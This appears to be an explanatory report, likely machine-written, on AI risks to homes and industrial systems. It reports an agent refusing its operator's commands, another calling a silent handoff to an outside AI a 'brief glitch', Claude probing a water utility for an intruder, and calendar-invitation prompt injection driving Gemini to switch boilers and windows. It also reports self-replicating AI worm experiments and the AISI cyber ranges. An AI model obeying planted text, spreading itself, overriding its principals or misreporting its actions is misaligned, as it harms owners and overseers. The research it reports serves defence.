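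It is also hard to say how many homes have these assistants. Thomas said that "tens of millions of members" were using Alexa+ about a month after its American release, but several members can live in one home, and many may own nothing more dangerous than a speaker. Amazon has sold more than 600 million devices and says that 97 percent of them can run Alexa+, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026), but the sales figure includes devices that people have since thrown away. Google lists countries rather than homes, and Home Assistant installations are difficult to count because they run on their owners' computers. Language models can probably operate at least one device in millions of homes. The number of homes where they can turn off the heating must be smaller, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

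### Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a home assistant could also work for someone other than the people who live there. They hid instructions in material that Google's Gemini assistants read for users, such as calendar invitations and emails. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the hidden text along with the real appointments and later acted on it. It turned on the boiler, opened the windows and switched the lights in the user's apartment.

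The researchers used only their own accounts, in a controlled setting, and filmed the results. They did not need to break into Google Home or any of the devices, because Gemini already had access to them. An attacker would have needed only the victim's email address and a way to get the message into her account.

Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from misusing another. Only a central model could start the specialised agents, which included one for the calendar and one for the home. But the central model also received whatever the calendar agent had read. It then started the home agent, as the design allowed, but it was following instructions from a stranger's invitation.

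Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 scenarios, three of which were physical. The others included reading out abuse, deleting appointments, locating the user, streaming video of her and copying the subject lines of her emails. They describe their own experiments for 11 of the 14. For disinformation, they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They inferred from what they had already made the assistant do that phishing and a self-spreading worm were also possible.

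The researchers rated each scenario using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. The method combines how much harm an attack could do with how easy it is. Ease is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest. The attacker could use an ordinary laptop (3), prepare in less than a day (3) and strike at any time (3). He needed a computing graduate's skills (2) and the victim's email address (2), and he relied on the victim doing something routine, such as asking about her meetings (2). The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or more means "very likely" under this method.

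The method scores harm to money, daily life, safety and privacy, and uses the worst of the four scores. The boiler and the lights scored as moderate harm, which made them high risk. The windows scored as critical, mainly because someone could photograph the occupant through them. Burglary scored one step lower.

In these ratings, "very likely" means that the attack is easy to carry out, not that anyone attempts it often. A light that comes on by itself rates as a high risk because the attack was so easy, even though the researchers considered its effect on the home negligible. They report that 73 percent of the scenarios rated high or worse, but their list has ten out of 14, which is 71 percent.

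### Google's fixes and the doubt about ordinary users

On 22 February 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that Nassi, Cohen and Yair have published in full, Google says it made the assistant ask for approval before sensitive operations, improved its filters for suspicious links and added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise and remove planted instructions. Google says these defences held when it reran the researchers' attacks, along with many variations. All of the defences reached users before the researchers published.

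Google called the scenarios "theoretical". That is a fair description of the worm, which nobody had built, but the researchers had filmed a boiler switching on.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much a full set of safeguards would help. Their set partly overlaps with Google's and includes comparing what the assistant does with and without the outside material. They judged that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, powerful computers, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. They lowered their risk rating from critical to medium for the windows, and from high to low for the boiler and lights.

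Those lower ratings are estimates. The average for ease falls to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely". If any one of the six scores were a point higher, the windows would be rated high risk again. Google's repeat of the attacks is better evidence, but Google did the testing itself. David C also warns that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

An ordinary owner might still doubt that this will happen to her. She would have to use Gemini for both her calendar and her home, and own a device worth attacking. Her calendar settings might keep out invitations from strangers. The researchers also knew exactly what was in the apartment, which a stranger would not know.

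The researchers reply that most people probably keep the default calendar setting, and that Google warns users that a stricter one may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. They give no figures for either point. Their better argument is that the attacker may be someone the victim knows. A former friend or a jealous partner may already be in her contacts and know that she has motorized windows. The study is therefore good evidence that someone could target a particular person, at least before the fixes. It is much weaker evidence of how many people attackers would target, and the researchers themselves mention that such attacks have rarely occurred outside research.

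### Mistakes and attacks in agents that run real devices

An assistant can also do the wrong thing with no attacker involved. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on 250 difficult requests from HomeBench. Each request involved several devices and mixed possible instructions with impossible ones. The models were scored from 0 to 100 using F1, which is high only if a model issues most of the right commands and few wrong ones. Without tuning, they scored between 34 and 87, and the best result after tuning was 90.

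The models did much worse at handling failures. In 25 test cases, which included power cuts, lost cloud services and conflicting sensor readings, every model scored below 50 with every method the researchers tried. The test was small, and the researchers chose the models partly for their low price, so stronger models might well do better.

The researchers also connected agents to a running Home Assistant system with dummy devices and some real, noncritical ones, including a light. They gave the agents wider access than the standard AI interface allows, because they found that interface too limited. An agent could switch the lights and write working automations. When the researchers asked it for information from a part of the system they had closed off, it tried the tools it had and failed, because the restriction did not depend on the model's cooperation.

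*SMH-Bench* (2026) covers more models but uses only simulated homes, the largest with 135 devices. It checks whether the home ends up in the right state after each of 1,100 tasks. The 13 models handled explicit commands and simple questions relatively well but were unreliable at automation, ambiguous requests, remembering a person's preferences and navigating complicated homes.

This pattern of errors offers owners little protection against a single hostile command, because "turn off the heating" is an explicit instruction, the kind models handle best. The errors would protect owners more against a long campaign. To keep a house cold for a week, an agent would have to notice that the owner had turned the heating back on, work out what had changed and recover when a device dropped off the network. The 2026 tests suggest that cheaper models, at least, are bad at this.

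The home that Zhan and colleagues automated had three agents, which ran on models from three different companies and coordinated by messaging one another. In daily use, each agent built up its own version of the shared information, and these versions drifted apart without any warning. If three agents in one household can lose track of a common plan, we shouldn't assume that thousands would coordinate easily.

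In the same home, an agent stopped trusting the message service after obviously forged messages appeared there, because it could not tell them from real ones. It refused its operator's commands until a person confirmed them through a separate messaging app. This could easily pass for disobedience, but the agent was being cautious and had no aim of its own. The owner was still locked out, and an attacker could use that caution to keep an owner from taking back control.

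Other failures made the agents harder to supervise. When the researchers cut the Wi-Fi connection of the agent that ran on a phone, they could not instruct it or see what it was doing for nearly 36 seconds. In another test, they gave the same agent more data than its local model could handle, and its software silently passed the work to an outside AI provider. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch". These observations come from one household, so they are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

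### Why permission for one home doesn't reach a city

An owner's permission covers only her own devices. Google may run the same model for many homes, but each request normally includes only one household's device list and permissions.

An outsider could try to hijack many assistants separately. Nassi and colleagues point out that this takes almost no extra effort, since the attacker only has to send more invitations. But not every invitation would give the attacker control of a home. Suppose he sends a million, one recipient in ten uses an assistant linked to both calendar and home, and one in ten of those recipients has heating the assistant can switch off. These shares are invented, but they would give him at most 10,000 homes, fewer than half the number in Xcel's scheme. Calendar settings and filters could reduce that number further.

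The houses would also go cold at different times over several days, because planted text takes effect only after each owner happens to ask her assistant about her calendar. Xcel, by contrast, could change thousands of thermostats at once. Google would learn of the attack from the first complaints and could then block the message for everyone.

One agent could have permission to control many homes if, for example, a letting company connected it to every flat it manages. Home Assistant already lets outside AI programs use its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. But each home runs its own copy of Home Assistant, so someone would have to set up the connection home by home. A company might do this gradually, for good commercial reasons, until one agent could control a small group of homes.

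Reaching millions of homes would require control of something they share, such as the assistant platform. Someone who controlled that platform could change the instructions that every household's assistant receives, or replace the model itself. This is the central-service route again, and the owners' permission would only determine which devices were exposed. A fault in a widely used model could also cause the same mistake in many homes without communication between them, as Nest's faulty update did in 2016.

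An attack could also spread by itself. The worm that the researchers described would collect addresses from a victim's email and send the same hidden instructions to her contacts, whose assistants might then do the same. Each new victim would add another home's permissions without the attacker having to choose her. The attack would therefore not depend on what any one owner had allowed, and it would keep gaining access that nobody had meant to give.

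## Can AI models take over and spread across devices they were never given?

Criminals broke into millions of household devices before AI models could do the work for them. Their programs were simple, and each worked against only a few kinds of product. AI models could remove that limit, letting a single attacker or program break into televisions, cameras and thermostats.

### What Mirai and Kimwolf achieved without AI

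In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices, to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic in a distributed denial-of-service attack. The flood also hit Dyn, one of the largest American operators of the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* Sony estimated its lost revenue at about $2.7 million.

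Mirai infected devices including cable routers and internet-connected cameras. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that researchers had not thought such devices would be useful to an attacker. Mirai searched the internet for devices and tried factory-set passwords, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a newer botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than 2 million devices by January 2026. Two thirds of them were Android TV streaming boxes with no built-in security or authentication. Kimwolf used the infected devices to commit advertising fraud, take over people's online accounts and send floods of traffic that could keep a website offline for days.

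Home routers normally block outside connections, but Kimwolf got past them by tunnelling back through residential proxy networks, which route their customers' traffic through people's home connections.

The security firm Synthient cautiously estimates that Kimwolf includes just over 2 million devices, many of them in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Synthient also saw about 12 million internet addresses connected with Kimwolf each week, according to SecurityWeek, but one box can appear under several addresses because internet providers often give a home a new one.

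### Why one flaw reaches one kind of device

A security flaw is specific to a particular piece of software. A program that exploits it follows steps that someone wrote for that software, and it must also be able to run on the device's processor. Mirai ran on several kinds of processor, but Bailey points out that each additional kind took human work, at the very least to translate the program for it. Kimwolf got in mainly through one debugging service that many boxes left open to strangers, which helps explain why so many of the devices it infected were the same sort of product.

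The maker can stop a worm like this by patching the flaw, but only if owners install the patch, and often they don't. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that did worldwide damage in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Owners of cheap devices may have no patch to install, because some manufacturers have gone out of business (The Irish Times, *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV*, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the only way to fix a home router is to buy another one (*AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*).

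The variety of devices has still given owners some protection. A criminal who wanted to control a hundred kinds of device might have to prepare a hundred attacks, and an electronic lock that sold 5,000 units would not be worth weeks of work. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think this could change because AI agents may be "much more willing than human attackers" to put in the effort, as quoted in The Irish Times. Cost is a simpler explanation than willingness, because if an agent can study an obscure lock for a few cents, somebody will eventually have it do so.

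Bailey also expects AI's main effect to be economic. He thinks it will change who does the work of building botnets and shift costs between attackers and defenders, but won't make new kinds of attack possible. Cheaper labour could be enough to let criminals take over a mixed population of devices, the third of the four scales, because the work of preparing so many separate attacks was what held them back.

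### A worm that worked out its own attacks

To spread by itself, a model would have to copy its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model can obtain resources, get its weights out of the computer that holds them, install itself on another computer and stay there. They found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving rapidly.

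Guan and colleagues argue that small models are more capable than such tests suggested. They say a small model often reasons correctly about which weakness to try but can't supply the exact commands. They therefore ran one with software that kept its notes, looked up published information about flaws and carried out routine steps. This was an unaltered open-weight model from 2025, one whose weights anyone could download. It fitted on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

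They built a worm around this model and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers). The network imitated a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices, and the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine. Five of the 33 represented machines with GPUs, which could run the model. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to the stronger ones.

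The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each and gave the worm no human help. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8 percent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified correctly, gives 73.8 percent, so the researchers may have used the wrong total.

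In a single attempt, the worm identified the right flaw 82 percent of the time and gained administrator control 44 percent of the time. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. Other copies could try again, which made up for many of these mistakes. If each try had an independent 44 percent chance, at least one of five would succeed about 94 percent of the time, yet nearly a third of the machines had not been taken over after a week. Some of them were probably too hard for this model to break into, however often it tried.

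The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up published information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An office that takes a month to install security updates would be exposed to such a worm for most of that month.

Its copies coordinated better than the three household agents that Zhan and colleagues observed, whose shared information became inconsistent. Guan and colleagues left much of the coordination to ordinary software. Each agent reserved a machine before attacking it, to avoid duplicating effort, and could use passwords that other copies had found. If a GPU machine dropped out, the software sent its share of the questions elsewhere. This shows that about 20 agents can divide up the work of spreading without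 agreeing on a plan in conversation.

A real office would be harder to take over in some ways, because many of its machines would have no known flaw and its staff might notice the intrusion. The worm may also have spread unrealistically fast, because it did not have to set up its model on each GPU machine it captured. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so all the copies used a shared pool of them. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm succeeded in setting up its model in 22 of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would have added. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

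The worm also needed at least one powerful GPU, which a company may own but few households do.

### A model spread over fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether cheap devices could supply the computing power instead. They work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and they published their results on 12 October 2026. In the five-step process they studied, a model finds a device, gains the ability to run programs on it, copies the weights to it, gets a model running there and starts again from the new device. They tested parts of this process in separate experiments, but no single experiment covered all of it on real consumer hardware.

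For one experiment, researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes at about $55 each. Each box had between one and four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), so the researchers divided the model among all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the boxes could write roughly 25,000 words a day. The researchers owned the boxes and did not have to break into them.

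Running a model this way would be harder for a worm in people's homes. If each box is switched on and connected 95 percent of the time (an invented and perhaps generous figure), all 15 are available together only 46 percent of the time. The worm could keep spare copies of each slice, but it would need more boxes. The boxes might also be in different homes, with slower connections between them than in a laboratory.

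In another experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to get a model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. The hardware ranged from small developers' boards to Apple computers and data-centre chips, and some of it is far more powerful than any kitchen appliance. According to volny.centrum.cz, Anthropic names ovens, refrigerators and robot vacuums as possible future hosts for part of a model.

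When the smaller model's copies left notes for their successors, its success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. But getting a model running was slow, taking the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150, according to the Czech article.

The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The researchers started an agent on one device, and it had to reach the others and set up a model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models they tried could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work.

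But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. Its own files take up more than a terabyte, so even with four gigabytes per box, it would take at least 250 boxes to hold them. The models that could finish the sequence were too big for the boxes.

The simulated devices also had their debugging service open with no password, so breaking in took almost no skill. Some unbranded TV boxes ship with the same opening, and Kimwolf has used it to break into real ones. The result is much weaker evidence that a model could break into an oven from a company that employs security engineers.

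Bailey objects to the word "self-replicating" because a worm usually puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, and a model divided among 15 boxes does not. He thinks a real AI botnet would put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. He agrees that an AI adapting an attack to unfamiliar devices would be new, but he did not find Anthropic's demonstration of this compelling.

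### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They say worms that carry such a model "may be possible soon after". News reports have tended to merge the two predictions. Only the first has a date, and it concerns small models' ability in the simplified test, so it could come true without a worm appearing in anyone's home.

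By the end of October 2026, there was no sign that the prediction had come true. The two experts Engadget interviewed then still described self-replicating models as a future development. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, but he acknowledged that Anthropic's staff may know things about current research that he does not. Bailey expects such models to arrive but calls their form and consequences "a completely open question".

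A study by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the forecast some support. AI agents in the study had to break into a machine through a flawed web application and leave a running copy of a model there. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, depending on the flaw. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 percent with less than a quarter as many parameters. A success rate of one in three is enough for a worm to spread if it can keep trying unnoticed. But the smaller model ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU that costs far more than a TV box, so a worm would need suitable hardware as well as a capable model.

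Anthropic's strongest model in that study, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, but it copied a Qwen model. To copy its own weights, it would first have to steal them from Anthropic. A worm could also use a model hosted by a commercial provider and pay for it with stolen accounts, a variant that Anthropic's report discusses, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. The worm would then need hardly any computing power on the devices it infects, but the provider could cut it off by closing the accounts.

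Nobody outside Anthropic had verified its results when they appeared, as Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois pointed out in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). He still found them unsurprising and in line with other recent work. Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to bring in rules that would hold back smaller rivals, and the company filed to sell shares to the public soon after the report came out. Such motives are a stronger reason to repeat the tests than to disbelieve the results, because Guan's team in Toronto and Cambridge, which had no stake in Anthropic's success, had already built a spreading AI worm.

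Chandrasekaran thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger danger than AI systems acting on their own. The experiments fit his view, because in all of them researchers gave the models the task of spreading. The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do when someone wants them to spread.

### From one device to two million

In its report, Anthropic expects an AI worm to double in number over days. Starting from one device, 21 doublings would produce 2,097,152 infected devices, slightly more than Synthient's estimate for Kimwolf. That would take 63 days if the worm doubled every three days, or 147 days if it doubled every seven.

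Most of the growth would come at the end. With a three-day doubling time, the worm would have about a thousand devices after 30 days, few enough to escape notice among billions. It would grow from about 260,000 to 2 million in the last nine days. Defenders who waited until it was causing obvious trouble would have little time left to stop it.

The calculation assumes every infected device can infect others, but a single TV box cannot run the larger model. If a copy needs 15 boxes, 2 million boxes hold about 133,000 copies, the figure volny.centrum.cz reports from Anthropic's estimate. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which is 51 days if each doubling takes three days and 119 days if each takes seven. The spread might well be slower, because each new copy would have to capture 15 boxes before it could do anything. The 2 million boxes together would have at most the computing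 power of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

Growth also depends on how many successors each copy makes before someone removes it. If the average is more than one, the number of copies can keep rising. If each copy makes only 0.9 successors, a single copy leads to about ten in total, including itself, before the worm dies out. If copies make 1.1 successors each and then disappear, their number doubles about every seven generations, or about every three weeks if copying takes three days.

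Defenders therefore don't have to catch every copy. An AI worm would also be easier to detect than an ordinary one because its weights take up several gigabytes. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers expect such transfers to leave a noticeable trace. A worm that copied itself more slowly to avoid detection would give defenders more time to find it. Detection still depends on someone watching for the worm, which the owner of a $55 TV box usually doesn't do.

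Even an undetected worm would eventually slow down, because most of its attempts would reach devices that it already held or could not enter. Guan's worm went from one machine to about 21 in a week, or roughly four and a half doublings, but it could not have kept up that pace for another week because its network had only 33 target machines. Kimwolf's size shows that at least 2 million weak devices existed at the start of 2026, but not how many more there are. Anthropic's researchers call their estimate of the spread rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

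### Using a device's processor and operating its heater

Kimwolf's operators wanted internet connections, and an AI worm of the kind Anthropic describes would need memory and processing power. Neither requires a device to do anything physical, and a TV box has no heater or lock to control. The IoT devices in Guan's network were virtual machines, so they had no physical parts to control either.

Hackers break into appliances that have actuators. Schneier told Scripps News that they already get into refrigerators to mine Bitcoin and steal login details. Such an intruder has good reason to keep the refrigerator cold, because an owner who notices that it has stopped cooling may unplug it. A large botnet is therefore weak evidence of physical danger. But an attacker who wanted to do harm could stay hidden while a worm spread and use the actuators only afterward.

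A model would first have to work out which commands make each kind of device act. Taking over an oven's networked computer does not automatically provide them. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Anthropic's researchers tested whether a model could do this. The nearest evidence is Qwen's success in getting a model running on unfamiliar hardware, which also takes trial and error. A capable model could probably work out a thermostat's commands, especially where the maker follows a published standard, but this is a guess.

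If a model worked out how to control one type of thermostat, an ordinary program could then send the same command to every thermostat of that type, as Mirai's fixed code did with its floods of traffic. A large model on a rented server could work out the commands for a hundred products, and a small program on each device could carry them out, so the worm would not need to run a language model on the devices themselves. This is close to the arrangement Bailey expects. For owners, the evidence in Anthropic's report that a model can cope with unfamiliar devices is therefore more relevant than the demonstration with the 15 TV boxes.

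An intruder can also use a hijacked device that has no actuator to reach one that does. A TV box, for example, may be on the same home network as the heating controls. Zhan and colleagues automated a home in which the message service accepted illegitimate commands. In a home like that, an intruder on a TV box could switch the lights without hacking the lights themselves. A Matter lamp would be harder to control, because it takes commands only from platforms that its owner has added.

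The worm would still have to act on many homes at once. Anthropic's researchers expect it to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, but that would also leave nobody to tell its copies when to act. If the copies took instructions from a server, defenders could try to seize or block it. An attacker could avoid this by writing a date into the program, so that every copy turned off its heater at the same hour without needing a message. The attacker could not then change the plan or respond when owners turned the heating back on.

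Most of the home computers that intruders have captured in large numbers were built to carry data or show television. Factories and utilities, however, have computers built solely to operate physical equipment such as valves and motors, and an intruder who can send one of them a valid command can control that equipment.

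## Can AI systems reach industrial control equipment?

The computer that opens a gas valve in a heating plant usually sits behind several other networks. An intruder has to get through them to send it a command, and has to know which command would do harm. In May 2026 an AI model completed an attack of this kind in a simulation. A few months earlier, an intruder working with AI models got no further than a login page at a real water utility.

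### From the office to the gas valve

A plant that burns gas to heat water for a town might have two networks. The office network holds email, invoices and maintenance plans on ordinary computers. A firewall, which blocks unapproved connections, separates it from the control network. On the control network, a supervisory system, known as SCADA, gathers temperatures and pressures from the whole site for operators to watch and passes on their commands. Small, sturdy computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) each run one part of the process. One PLC might read the water temperature several times a second and adjust the gas valve to hold the water at a target temperature, called the set point. Engineers call this layered plan the Purdue model.

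A plant where a fault could hurt someone usually also has a separate safety system, with its own sensors, controller and means of cutting off the gas. Its only function is to shut the process down when the pressure or temperature passes a limit. If an intruder made the PLC hold the gas valve open, the water would get hotter until the safety system cut off the gas. To burst the boiler, he would also have to defeat the safety system, and in a well-designed plant he can't do that from the PLC. Plants that put the PLC and the safety system on one network to save money lose some of this protection.

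A heating plant's safety system protects people and machinery from the process, but it doesn't keep customers warm, because a plant that has shut down safely delivers no heat. Cutting off a town's heat therefore requires much less than wrecking the plant. An attacker can stop the controllers or trigger a safety shutdown, and the outage then lasts until the staff can restart the plant.

An intruder who takes over an accountant's computer gets into the office network, but the firewall should still block him from connecting to the PLC. He has to find one of the few machines that legitimately connect to both networks, such as a server that sends production figures to the office or one that lets maintenance engineers log in from home.

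An intruder who reaches the PLC faces a new difficulty, because a controller mostly holds numbers without explanations. A value of 850 might be a set point of 85.0 degrees, a pump's speed or a count of operating hours. Its meaning has to come from the plant's drawings, the PLC's program or the people who work there. An intruder who guesses wrong may change nothing or may set off an alarm. To make a process run badly while it appears to run well, the intruder has to understand that particular process. Stopping a controller altogether takes only knowledge of that make of controller, which is available in a manual.

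Some industrial equipment has no such layers around it, as the attacks on shops' refrigeration controllers in 2026 showed.

### The Cooling Tower test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on industrial equipment called "Cooling Tower". It is a cyber range, a network of simulated machines in which experts have planted a sequence of weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a kind of technology that The Decoder says is used in power plants and factories. The range includes both office and industrial systems, and the model starts with some access to the network.

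AISI had earlier relied on puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden piece of text on a server. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute wanted tests closer to real networks because a model can find the text without understanding how the server connects to anything else and without making anything happen in the world. For industrial systems, he suggested that testers could emulate part of a controller's hardware to see whether the model affects it.

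In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, although it became the first model to finish AISI's other range, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show the model is weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in Cooling Tower's IT sections.

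In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The same checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April. So in at least three runs, the model got through both the IT sections and the industrial part.

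Ten attempts give only a rough success rate: three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the seven-step range went unsolved for longer than the 32-step one, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A 30 percent chance may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, as the copies of Guan and colleagues' worm did. Money would hardly limit the attacker either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that a long run on its ranges costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos.

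In a real plant, though, a failed attempt may alert staff, who can then remove the intruder. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The July post still lists the same gaps, but AISI is developing harder tests that include defences. The May success is good evidence that a model can get through a small, unguarded network to a simulated industrial target, but weak evidence that it could do so in a plant where staff are watching for intruders.

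AISI's July post gives no Cooling Tower score for any later model, but it reports that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. Mythos Preview came out in April, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026 if the same gap held. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos's unusually large jump. If an open-weight model did match it, no company could monitor its use or withdraw it.

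More recent tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cover computer systems in general, but they are relevant to the absence of defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent at evading detection, compared with 51 percent for Sol. If those results carry over to industrial plants, models have recently become better at breaking in but not much better at staying unnoticed. This matters because an intruder who needs a week inside a plant to learn how it works has to stay unnoticed the whole time.

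### An intruder with AI at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used commercial AI models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security firm Gambit Security recovered many of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of those files, most of them programs written by AI.

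Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data. Claude's main tool had 17,000 lines of code in 49 modules. Its techniques were all already public, but Claude's speed impressed Dragos. When something failed, Claude rewrote its tools within hours, a job that would traditionally take days or weeks.

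The intruder asked Claude for a general survey of the utility's office network and had shown no interest in industrial equipment. During the survey, Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office. Claude identified the server as a possible way into the control systems, rated it a valuable target and studied the supplier's documentation. It then tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had got into the control network.

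Claude had found one of the few machines that connect the two sides of a plant, but it couldn't guess the password. The case is evidence about whether AI models can find such machines, but it doesn't test their process knowledge, because Claude never reached a controller. An intruder who knows nothing about water treatment might have scrolled past that server, but Claude explained what it was within hours of his break-in, so more people could now attempt an attack that used to need a specialist.

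The intruder used AI as a tool, but the model played an unusually large part in choosing the target. He decided to rob the utility and told Claude to look for anything useful, and Claude pointed him towards the equipment that moves the utility's water. Someone who reads only the outcome could mistake this for an AI system acting on its own plan to target a water supply.

Dragos, an industrial security firm, said that it had not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models gave attackers no new techniques specific to industrial systems. Its advice to buy more monitoring fits its business, but its doubts about AI are easier to trust because they make the threat sound smaller.

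### Thirty Polish wind and solar sites in one day

Human attackers have got much further. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, attributes the attacks to a single group and compares them to arson because their only aim was destruction.

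Each farm feeds electricity into the grid through a substation, usually unstaffed, which the grid company supervises from a distance. The attackers damaged the substations' communication and control equipment, so the grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access that they might also have interrupted generation, but losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

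The attackers had access to the farms, coordinated their actions and intended harm. They also changed passwords and settings to slow repairs. The attack had almost no physical effect that customers could notice, because the equipment the attackers broke carried messages and the turbines didn't depend on it.

Attacking so many sites on one day took less coordination than the number of sites suggests, because every farm had the same make of remote-access device, which was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second check. CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords from site to site, so one stolen password may have given access to many farms. The attackers erased the records that could have confirmed this. They seem to have automated part of the destruction rather crudely. When an attempt on one device failed, the attack did not continue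 to the remaining devices in that part of the network. An agent like the one in Guan and colleagues' worm would probably have tried another method and moved on to the other devices. More sites might have lost more equipment, though the farms would presumably have kept generating electricity.

At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to wipe the company's computers, but security software blocked the attempt. Somebody had explored the plant's network between March and July, particularly interested in its industrial systems, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same group. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the attacks did not affect energy generation or distribution.

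### The second heat plant

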